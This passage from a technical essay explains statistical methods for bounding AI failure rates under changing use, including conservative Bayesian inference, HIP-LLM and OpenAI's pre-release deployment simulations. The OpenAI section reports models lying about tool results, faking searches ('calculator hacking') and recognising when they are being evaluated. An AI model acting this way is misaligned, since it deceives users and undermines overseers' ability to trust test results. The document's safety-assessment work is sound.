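The second problem was to classify land use in satellite images into 62 categories. The four models trained on images taken up to 2013, and the question was which would do best on images from 2016 to 2018. Three had first learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images.

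| Model | Average loss, past images | Accuracy, past images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet, training for stability across environments | 2.44 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The models were almost equally accurate on past images, and the DenseNet trained for stability had the lowest average loss. But CLIP WiSE-FT had clearly the lowest worst-subpopulation loss on those images, and it was the most accurate on the later images. Two further comparisons, between other versions of CLIP WiSE-FT and two older networks, gave the same result.

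This is encouraging, but rescaling may have given CLIP WiSE-FT a new advantage. Its average loss on past images was originally only 1.6, so Li and colleagues removed its head start by rescaling its confidence until its average loss matched the highest among the other models. The loss is extremely high when a model is confident and wrong, so a model that is never very confident has few of the extreme losses that dominate the worst subpopulations. The later results fit this explanation. On African images, CLIP WiSE-FT's accuracy was 0.38, far below its overall 0.61 on past images, yet its loss was only slightly higher, at 3.08 against 2.78. Rescaling doesn't affect accuracy, so the model really did perform better on the later images, but it is uncertain whether the method would have favoured it as clearly without the rescaling.

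The worst-case losses also depended heavily on the choice of attributes. They were moderate with only region and year, but rose sharply when Li and colleagues added the correct land-use category, because some categories are much harder than others. Adding the category makes sense if the mix of categories could change, as it did in Africa, where the later images contained many more residential buildings.

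### When the test contains no failures

The method is of little use for the clean tests we began with. If the loss is a failure indicator and nothing fails, the regression predicts a risk of 0 for every input. The predictions then match the results exactly, so the correction and the estimated variance are both 0, and the method gives a worst-subpopulation rate of 0 with a zero-width interval for every α. With three failures in 3,900 tests, the calculation is no longer trivial, but the regression has only three examples from which to learn what the failures have in common. Li and colleagues leave a thorough study of losses that are 0 or 1 to future work.

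After a test with no failures, the remaining upper bound is 3/(αn), which combines the rule of three with the bound p/α. For α = 1/15, showing that the failure rate is at most 0.001 takes 45,000 tests without a failure. The assistant tested in its original shares requires the same number, because in both cases failing inputs could become fifteen times as frequent and the testers have done nothing to prepare for it. Naming the strata reduces the number to 3,900 because testers then know where to put the extra tests.

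A graded score can help to find strata worth naming. Suppose raters mark each of the assistant's answers from 0 to 10 for how close it came to causing harm. Even if no answer counts as a failure, the regression can identify which inputs produce near misses. Li and colleagues suggest using such high-risk regions to direct further data collection. If the near misses are concentrated in tool tasks that delete or overwrite files, the assessor can make these tasks a separate stratum. If they make up at most 5% of deployment inputs, the stratum needs 150 tests without a failure for a limit of 0.001. The testers should draw new inputs for these tests, because the original ones were used to choose the stratum.

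## Intervals from sets of prior beliefs, for software and for language models

The rule of three and its extension to strata use only test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how earlier versions of the system performed or how thoroughly the developer verified the code around the model. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed results. The assessor then rescales these products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

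When failures are few, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. A common choice is the beta distribution Beta(a, b), which has roughly the effect of a failures and b successes seen before the test. After f failures in n tests, the average failure rate under the posterior is

$$\frac{a+f}{a+b+n}$$

Suppose an assessor has no reason to prefer any particular values of a and b between 1 and 3. The assessor can keep the whole set of priors and report the lowest and highest posterior averages. If the invented assistant passes 450 tasks with tools, the average ranges from 0.0022 to 0.0066. If it fails 45 of 4,500, the range is only 0.0102 to 0.0107. The ends of each range are again lower and upper expectations, with a set of priors in place of the ambiguity set.

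### Conservative Bayesian inference

A set of beta distributions still commits the assessor to a shape that may be unjustified. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a confidence θ that the failure rate r is no higher than some small value ε. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) call ε the engineering goal in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* and suggest basing θ on simulations, verification of the safety mechanisms and the record of similar systems.

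Suppose the assessor wants to claim that r is at most b, a value above ε, after n independent tests without a failure. Many priors agree with the stated confidence, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least. The probability of a clean test, (1 − r)ⁿ, falls as r rises. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of θ at ε, where a clean test is less likely than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as a false claim allows. The posterior probability of the claim is then at least

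$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

and it reaches a required level c once

$$n \ge \ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta} \Big/ \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the engineering goal in their example is one hundredth of that rate. An assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor with θ = 0.1 needs 476 million. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

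For the assistant, suppose ε is 0.0001, b is 0.001, and the tests come from the deployment distribution. The claim then requires 830 clean tests if θ is 0.9, 3,270 if θ is 0.5 and 5,710 if θ is 0.1, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. The two methods require the same number of tests when θ is about 0.56. If θ is 0.95, the assessor needs no tests, so a reviewer should check the basis for θ before considering the number of tests.

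The theorem also applies when the profile is uncertain. If testers draw inputs in proportion to the assistant's upper shares, the assistant's failure rate under any permitted profile is at most 1.3 times its rate on the test mix. The assessor can then state the prior belief about the test mix and show that the failure rate there is at most 0.001/1.3. With θ = 0.9, this takes about 1,120 tests without a failure.

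These reductions partly reflect a different meaning of "95%". The rule of three limits the chance that an unacceptable system passes, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior belief and the tests. Zhao and colleagues compare the two because people base decisions on both, but neither can be converted into the other.

No number of failure-free tests can support a bound below ε, because the assessor's stated belief doesn't include how the confidence is spread over failure rates below ε.

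A single failure can reverse the advantage of a strong prior belief. The least favourable prior then moves the probability θ from ε down to the lowest possible failure rate. A failure is very unlikely at that rate, so observing one counts heavily against the belief. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a lower limit on the rate. If the assistant's rate cannot be below one in a million, one failure raises the number of tests needed for θ = 0.9 from 830 to about 7,660, compared with 4,740 for the ordinary confidence limit after one failure. With a lower limit of zero, no amount of testing would be enough. For a language model that is almost certain to fail sometimes, the extra testing required after a failure matters more than the testing saved when there are no failures.

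Developers also want to reuse evidence after an update. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a second confidence, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose it is 80%, with the assistant's other numbers unchanged. The new version then needs about 2,330 clean tests if the old version has no tests, 2,240 if the old version has 3,000 clean tests, and 5,210 if it has 30,000. More good evidence about the old version eventually increases the number of tests the new one needs, because under the least favourable prior, such a record comes from an old version that was almost perfect and a new one just above the limit. If the second confidence is 99%, the 3,000 clean tests of the old version are enough without any tests of the new one.

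### Correlated tests

The formula assumes that test results are independent, given the failure rate r. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model has a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals r, and results cluster if λ is larger. At λ = 1 every test has the same result as the first, so a system with failure rate r passes a series of any length with probability 1 − r.

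Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that results cluster. When φ is at most 1 − θ, the least favourable prior assigns it to a system just above the limit b whose results are perfectly correlated. Ignoring the possibility that results alternate, which hardly matters after a clean test, the lowest posterior probability of the claim becomes

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n + \varphi(1-b)}$$

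The last term does not shrink as n grows. The table shows the effect on the assistant with θ = 0.9 and b = 0.001.

| Clean tests | Independent, ε = 0.0001 | φ = 0.01, ε = 0.0001 | φ = 0.01, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| 30,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.818 | 0.989 |
| 50,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.378 | 0.989 |

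With a 1% doubt about independence, confidence peaks at around 4,500 tests and then falls towards zero, because a good system with a failure rate of 0.0001 has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 independent tests, while the unacceptable but perfectly correlated system has a 99.9% chance. Confidence does not fall like this if θ is the probability that the system has no faults, as in the last column, but few people would believe that a language model has none.

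In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% bound of 0.000047 on the failure rate if the tests are assumed independent. Assigning a prior probability of 0.35% to positive correlation between the tests raises the bound to 0.1, about two thousand times as high.

In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find the same rise and fall when the assessor does specify a full prior for the failure rate. They suggest that an unreliable system might keep passing because the tests may be unrepresentatively easy or the oracle may miss failures. Both could happen with a language model whose test prompts come from one template and whose answers go to one automated judge. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out either problem, but prompts from an unrelated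 source could show whether the original tests were too easy, and checking the judge against answers known to be wrong could show whether it misses failures.

A few failures can help here, because a series that contains both failures and successes cannot be perfectly correlated. Confidence can then again approach certainty as successes accumulate, though only after many more tests.

### Stratum shares from a usage log

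An assessor can treat the operational profile in the same way. Suppose a log contains M inputs, of which m_k belong to stratum k. The usual prior for a set of shares is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two classes. It requires a total weight s and an initial guess g_k for each share, and the posterior average is (m_k + s g_k)/(M + s). Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, as Tunctürk and colleagues present it, fixes s but allows every possible guess. The average share then ranges over

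$$\frac{m_k}{s+M} \;\le\; q_k \;\le\; \frac{m_k+s}{s+M}$$

We would get the same interval by adding s unseen inputs to the log and assuming that either all or none of them belong to stratum k. If the log is empty, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pilot of the assistant logs 100 inputs, and let s = 2.

| Stratum | Logged inputs | Lower share | Upper share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 84 | 0.824 | 0.843 |
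| Medical and legal questions | 10 | 0.098 | 0.118 |
| Tasks with tools | 6 | 0.059 | 0.078 |

With the known failure rates from the original example, the overall rate is highest if both unseen inputs are tool tasks and lowest if both are routine questions. The interval is 0.00077 to 0.00096, so its upper end is just below a tolerable rate of 0.001.

That result is far too reassuring for a log with six tool tasks, because the interval contains only the posterior means and leaves out the spread of each posterior. Under the prior least favourable to the claim, there is a 5% chance that the share of tool tasks exceeds about 0.126. At that share, with medical and legal questions still near 10%, the failure rate would be about 0.0014. An assessor who wants an upper limit on the share should take a high quantile of the posterior under each prior and then use the largest of these quantiles.

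### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply sets of priors to language models in a framework they call HIP-LLM, for hierarchical imprecise probability. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent draws from Q, this is

$$(1-R_Q)^n$$

The interval of 0.000235 to 0.00172 for the assistant's failure rate corresponds to an 18% to 79% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

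Claims about a limited period of use can be easier to support than claims about a failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start from a 90% belief that a vehicle's software has no dangerous faults. After a period without accidents, the chance of avoiding one for a further period five times as long is at least 94%, whatever the rest of the prior. They propose using this result to extend operation in stages. For a language model the starting belief would have to be weaker, so HIP-LLM estimates success rates from benchmark results.

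Its hierarchy has three levels. A model's tasks fall into domains, such as coding, and each domain contains subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. If the model succeeds on C_ij of N_ij tasks in subdomain j of domain i, and g_ij is its true success rate there, the assumptions are

$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(N_{ij}, g_{ij}), \qquad g_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(\mu_i\nu_i,\,(1-\mu_i)\nu_i)$$

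$$\mu_i \sim \text{Beta}(a_i, b_i), \qquad \nu_i \sim \text{Gamma}(c_i, d_i)$$

Here μ_i is the expected success rate in the domain, and ν_i describes how closely its subdomains cluster around that rate. Results in one subdomain therefore change the estimates for the others in its domain, while different domains remain independent. The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d, and the program calculates the posterior for many combinations of values. It then weights the success rates by the operational profile and reports the envelope, the range of results across the combinations.

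It is easy to make mistakes when translating a belief into these ranges. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent an assessor's expected success rate of 0.8 to 0.9 with a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 and b = 4 give an expected rate of 0.67, which the assessor had ruled out. In their default set, a and b run from 1 to 12, so the expected failure rate before testing is never below 1/13, or about 8%. An assessor interested in failure rates near 0.001 would have to replace that default or run enough tests to outweigh it.

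They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no usage data, so they weighted each benchmark by its size, which gave reading 85% of the total weight. Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in one reading set and 84% in the other, so raising the harder set's share of the reading weight from 10% to 90% lowers the model's expected success rate only from 0.89 to 0.85. GPT-4o has a much larger gap between the two sets, and the same change lowers its expected success rate from 0.87 to 0.59.

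The paper's overall ranking, which puts GPT-4o close behind Sonnet 4.5, is inconsistent with its table of accuracies. With the stated weights, those accuracies give about 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.80 to 0.81 for the other three. A success rate of 0.81 means a 12% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. As runs get longer, the envelopes first widen, then narrow because every model's chance of a perfect run approaches zero. A narrow envelope for a long run therefore does not mean the assessor knows the failure rate well.

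In a simulated test of 1,900 tasks in four subdomains, the true success rate was 0.5860. With the correct profile, the posterior medians for the different priors ranged from 0.5738 to 0.5816, a range that excludes the true rate. The 90% interval, which runs from the lowest 5% quantile to the highest 95% quantile over all the priors, was 0.5446 to 0.6100 and included the true rate. The same happened with two incorrect profiles. A single uninformative prior gave a 90% interval of 0.5486 to 0.6062, so most of the width came from the finite sample and only a little from the choice of prior. Yet Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend the lowest median as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions. It was below the true rate here, but it doesn't allow for a sample with unusually many successes by chance.

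HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent and that each runs in a new session. To test the effect of memory, its developers asked a model 300 questions in one continuous session, then recalculated the results with higher success rates on those questions. The envelopes moved smoothly, but the calculation still treated the results as independent, so it does not address the problem that Salako and Zhao describe.

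### Three models reading chemical records

In November 2026 Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems made of several models. To test their pipeline for extracting hazard statements, they submitted each of nine substances ten times to each of three models. They excluded three of the 270 calls, which failed for technical reasons. Two substances had one hazard statement, and the other seven had several. The stratum with one statement had an assumed share of 0.20.

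They also calculated the failure rate of a majority vote among the three models, assuming that the models fail independently and that the voting step fails once in a thousand tasks. As a check, they fitted the same kind of envelope to the votes from the recorded answers.

| System | Failures | Envelope for the failure rate | Reliability over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 | 0.69 to 0.995 |
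| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 | 0.009 to 0.016 |
| Majority vote, calculated | | 0.0357 to 0.0620 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Majority vote, from recorded answers | 1 of 90 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 | 0.60 to 0.89 |

Voting protected the system against its weakest model but did no better than the best model alone. For substances with several hazard statements, the lower ends of the two weaker models' envelopes are 0.1021 and 0.4234. If these models fail independently, they fail together on 4.3% of tasks and can outvote GPT-5-mini, whose lower end is 0.0003. If the voting step itself failed on 5% of tasks, the envelope for the vote would worsen to 0.0830 to 0.1080, hardly better than Gemini's.

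The calculated failure rate for the vote is higher than the recorded one because the failures were not spread evenly. If the models failed independently, both weaker models would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. All seven of Gemini's failures came from a single substance, and all thirty of Qwen's came from three others. With so few substances, this could easily be chance. If one model fails on one of seven substances and another on three, each picked at random, the probability of no overlap is 4/7. The study therefore can't establish whether the models tend to fail on the same substances.

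None of the three models failed on a substance with one hazard statement, but the upper ends of their envelopes for that stratum were 0.0764, 0.1150 and 0.1370, with higher values for models that failed more often on the other stratum. This is because the hierarchy uses failures in one stratum to estimate the failure rate in the other. That is appropriate if the two kinds of page are difficult for the same reasons, but two substances are too few to tell whether they are.

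The vote's envelope is 0.0010 to 0.0336 for substances with one hazard statement and 0.0443 to 0.0691 for the others. If the share of substances with one statement can vary from 0.05 to 0.35, the overall envelope is 0.029 to 0.067, which is 45% wider than when the share is fixed at 0.20.

Counting substances instead of calls has a much larger effect. All of a model's runs on a substance then count as one result, so GPT-5-mini has nine successes instead of ninety. Its envelope becomes about nine times as wide, growing from 0.0005–0.0361 to 0.0038–0.3351, and its reliability over ten tasks could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.96. The envelope for the vote becomes 0.0484–0.4066, and the evidence no longer separates the vote from the best model. For nine clean substances under the assumed profile, a 95% upper limit that uses no prior would be about 0.28. The upper end of GPT-5-mini's envelope is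 higher even though it is only an average, so with this little data that upper end largely reflects the default priors.

Even the wider envelopes leave out sampling uncertainty, as Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Qwen failed on 30 of 70 runs with several hazard statements, and its envelope for that stratum is 0.4234 to 0.4369. An ordinary 95% interval for 30 failures in 70 independent runs is about 0.31 to 0.55, seventeen times as wide. The envelope is narrow because 70 runs are enough for the priors in the set to give nearly the same average, but that doesn't make the estimate of the failure rate precise. If the evidence is really three failures among seven substances, the 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.82.

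Most repeated tests fall between these two ways of counting. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same substance, ten runs on each of nine substances are worth

$$\frac{90}{1+9\rho}$$

independent runs for estimating the average failure rate. That is 90 if ρ is 0, about 16 if it is 0.5, and 9 if it is 1. Repeating a prompt is useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but for the failure rate, 90 different substances tested once each would have provided 90 independent results whatever the value of ρ.

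## Checking the width of the set against past deployments

The size of an ambiguity set is a judgement about how much use will change. In distributionally robust optimisation, researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, trying several sizes on data held back from the fitting. Salač and colleagues note that this often works well but lacks rigorous guarantees. Here it also can't show how far deployment will move from the test distribution, because the held-back data come from that distribution. Past releases are better evidence. If a developer forecast failure rates before each release and measured them afterwards, the forecast errors indicate how large a set the assessor would have needed.

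### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI published a record of this kind in July 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and deleted everything after each message, leaving what they call the prefix. The new model wrote the next reply, and a language model graded it, using a fixed prompt for each kind of failure. The share of failing replies was the forecast. After the release, the same graders judged the replies that real users received.

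In this method, the old model's prefixes are a sample from P and the new model's are a sample from Q. Both samples come from real use, so the shift between them is probably smaller than the shift from a handwritten benchmark to deployment.

The data cover about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of failure: 11 types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 types of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool results. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, the API, the coding product Codex, conversations with attachments, and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data, so the data can't support a set of input distributions for those uses.

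The team first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and froze revised forecasts on April 20, the day before any member looked at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts were still blind to them. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out retrospectively what the method would have predicted.

Over the 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 in failures per 100,000 replies.

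| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

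Calculator hacking means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Apart from this category, every GPT-5.4 forecast was within a factor of 4, and 15 of the 20 were within a factor of 2. But the nine largest errors were all underestimates, and no overestimate exceeded a factor of 1.5. An assessor who wants an upper bound should therefore consider the direction of past errors as well as their size.

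The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this naive forecast, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The simulation is thus most useful when behaviour changes, but nobody knows beforehand in which categories it will change. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both methods, but the naive forecast's largest miss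 was about fivefold, far smaller than the simulation's.

The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused failures before. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the usual test for 7. The simulation's rate estimates for GPT-5.4 were also closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the estimates it was compared with after seeing the outcomes.

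Measuring errors in known categories can't reveal a kind of failure nobody has listed, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations. It found no new kind of misbehaviour, and they conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, their sample of about 700,000 would contain 20 cases on average, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a kind of failure that appears ten times. The evidence for this assumption is a single retrospective case, in which the audit would have found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before the model's release. The method can't reliably detect much rarer failures, because one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

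### Changes in use and faults in the simulation

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Write r_old for its simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which was the forecast, and r_new for its simulated rate on its own. The forecast error is then a product:

$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\text{actual rate}}{r_{\text{new}}}$$

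The first factor measures the change in inputs, since the model and the simulation are the same on both sides. The second factor compares the simulation with the real product on inputs from the same deployment. An ambiguity set for inputs has to cover only the first factor.

With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even if the inputs contributed that much to the 21-fold miss, the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. An assessor who enlarged the ambiguity set to cover the whole miss would be attributing the simulation's error to a change in inputs. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either was small.

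Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in production. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a reply may depend on a web page or code repository that has changed since the original conversation. For coding agents inside OpenAI, they had a second model imitate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. For GPT-5.4, the estimated misalignment rates in simulated and real runs were also similar, which the judge's results alone would not prove.

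A test can also differ from production because the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave complete runs by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. The copy classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

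They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of alignment evaluations and 0.018% of production conversations. On these measures, and on a third that counted reasoning about oversight, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production. That is a good reason to base forecasts on them rather than on traditional tests. The figures don't measure how much the model's failure rate changes when it recognizes an evaluation, and reweighting the inputs can't correct for such a change.

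Assessors outside the company don't have its logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had shared their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Using 100,000 conversations for each of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

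Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For misaligned behaviour, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may be less useful for other companies' models because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues have also not tested such data for agents.

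### From past errors to an interval

The simplest way to use this record is to divide and multiply a new forecast by a factor taken from past errors. The intervals below are for a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies.

| Factor | Source of the factor | Lower rate per 100,000 | Upper rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Largest error with a faithful simulation | 4 | 25 |
| 5 | Upper end of the usual range of errors | 2 | 50 |
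| 21 | Largest error in any forecast | 0.5 | 210 |

To attach a probability to such an interval, the assessor has to assume something about how the next error relates to past ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the errors is equally likely. If GPT-5.4's 20 errors and the next one are exchangeable, each of the 21 has the same chance of being the largest, so the next error exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/21, or 4.8%. By the same argument, it exceeds the second-largest error, 3.5, with probability at most 2/21. Under this assumption, a factor of 5 would be enough about 90% of the time.

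That probability applies to a single forecast, but the next release will also have 20 categories. If all 40 errors are exchangeable, the largest is as likely to be among the new ones as among the old, so the chance that at least one new forecast misses by more than the old maximum is one half.

Even this is optimistic, because the categories are not exchangeable. They share the same traffic and simulation, so one fault can spoil several forecasts. They also differ in ways the assessor knows about. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, while harassment usually doesn't. Chance also matters more for a category with one failure per 100,000 replies than for one with 300.

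Treating each release as one observation avoids some of these problems but leaves only three. If releases were exchangeable, the worst error of the next release would exceed the worst errors of all three previous releases with probability up to 1/4, and an assessor would need 19 past releases to bring this down to 1/20. But releases aren't exchangeable either, because developers change their systems and simulations over time. They correct their simulations, which makes old errors too pessimistic, and they add tools and attract new users, which can make those errors too optimistic. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

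Past errors are therefore better as a check on a set than as a formula for one. An assessor could use them like this:

1. Before each release, record the forecasts, the current share of each stratum and the range claimed for it.

2. After the release, run the new model on prefixes from its own deployment, and separate each forecast error into the two factors above.

3. If a stratum's share left its range, or the change in inputs moved the failure rate outside the interval, widen the set. If the simulation was at fault, repair it. Until then, multiply the upper rate by a second factor. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 with a factor of 2.5 for inputs and 2 for the simulation has an upper rate of 50.

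4. Give most weight to releases that resemble the coming one. After a new tool, a price cut or a launch in another country, look for evidence about the effects of that change.

The invented assistant's upper rate is about six times its test average. OpenAI's record comes from a different product, so it doesn't justify lowering that factor to 2.5. Suppose, though, that the assistant has had tools through several releases, and tasks that used them never made up more than 4% of its total. With a 4% limit, the upper rate falls to 0.000676, or 2.4 times the test average. If the tools are new, there is no such history and the limit should stay at 15%.

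### Failure rates and density ratios

It is tempting to turn the factor of 2.5 into a cap on the density ratio, so that no kind of input could become more than 2.5 times as frequent. The data do not support this. With w for the density ratio and F for the failure indicator,

$$\frac{R_Q}{R_P} = \frac{E_P[wF]}{E_P[F]}$$

which is the average density ratio over the inputs on which the system fails. If a change in inputs raises the failure rate 2.5-fold, the ratio must have reached at least 2.5 somewhere, but it may have gone much higher. For example, suppose one kind of input causes a tenth of the failures and becomes 16 times as common, while the inputs behind the other failures stay as common as before. The failure rate then rises by a factor of 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 = 2.5.

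A stable failure rate doesn't cap the ratio either. If the inputs behind a tenth of the failures become ten times as common and the inputs behind the rest disappear, the rate stays the same. Inputs that the system handles correctly don't enter the average, so they could become fifty times as common without changing the current model's failure rate. The next model might fail on them. The evidence for a cap still has to come from the stratum shares in the logs.

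### When use keeps changing

The analysis so far has assumed a single deployment distribution for each release. Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model. The comparison suggests that the most recent prefixes give the best forecasts. It also means that an interval for the average over a release may be too narrow for a single week.

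The theory of sublinear expectations describes this situation directly. Let X₁, X₂, … be the failure indicators of successive tasks, and let the distribution behind each one be any member of the ambiguity set, whatever happened before. This is roughly what Peng means by independence. It allows the operational profile to change from task to task, even in response to earlier failures. Peng's law of large numbers, as Li, Liu and Lu (2023) present it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Maximal Distribution under Sublinear Expectation*, is

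$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \overline{E}\left[\varphi\left(\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{n}\right)\right] = \max_{\underline{r}\le r\le \overline{r}} \varphi(r)$$

for every function φ that doesn't change too steeply, where r̲ and r̄ are the lower and upper failure rates. If φ is the distance from the interval between them, the right side is 0. So the observed failure rate ends up inside the interval, or as close to it as we like, under every sequence of distributions that the set permits.

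The same paper gives a bound on the error. If d is the distance of the observed rate from the interval, then for failure indicators

$$\overline{E}[d^2] \le \frac{\overline{r}}{n}$$

This is because each task's failure probability, given everything that came before, lies in the interval, so the average of these probabilities does too. The observed rate differs from that average only by chance, and the mean square of the difference is at most r̄/n. For the assistant, r̄ is 0.00172, so after a million tasks the observed rate's typical distance outside the interval is at most about 0.00004.

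Under the law, the observed rate need not settle on one value. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) illustrates this with urns in which between 30% and 40% of the balls are black. If every draw comes from the same urn, the share of black balls drawn converges to that urn's composition, so the observer eventually learns it. If each draw comes from a different urn, the share may keep moving between 30% and 40% forever, and past draws need not narrow the range for the next one. Usage logs can therefore narrow an ambiguity set only to the extent that usage is stable.

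### Estimating the bounds from time windows

The law suggests estimating the two bounds from logs by dividing the past into time windows, calculating the failure rate in each, and taking the smallest and largest rates. Li, Liu and Lu show that these are the maximum-likelihood estimates in an idealised model where every window is long enough that chance does not affect its failure rate. In that model, all the windows' rates lie between the true bounds, so the estimated interval may be too narrow but cannot be too wide.

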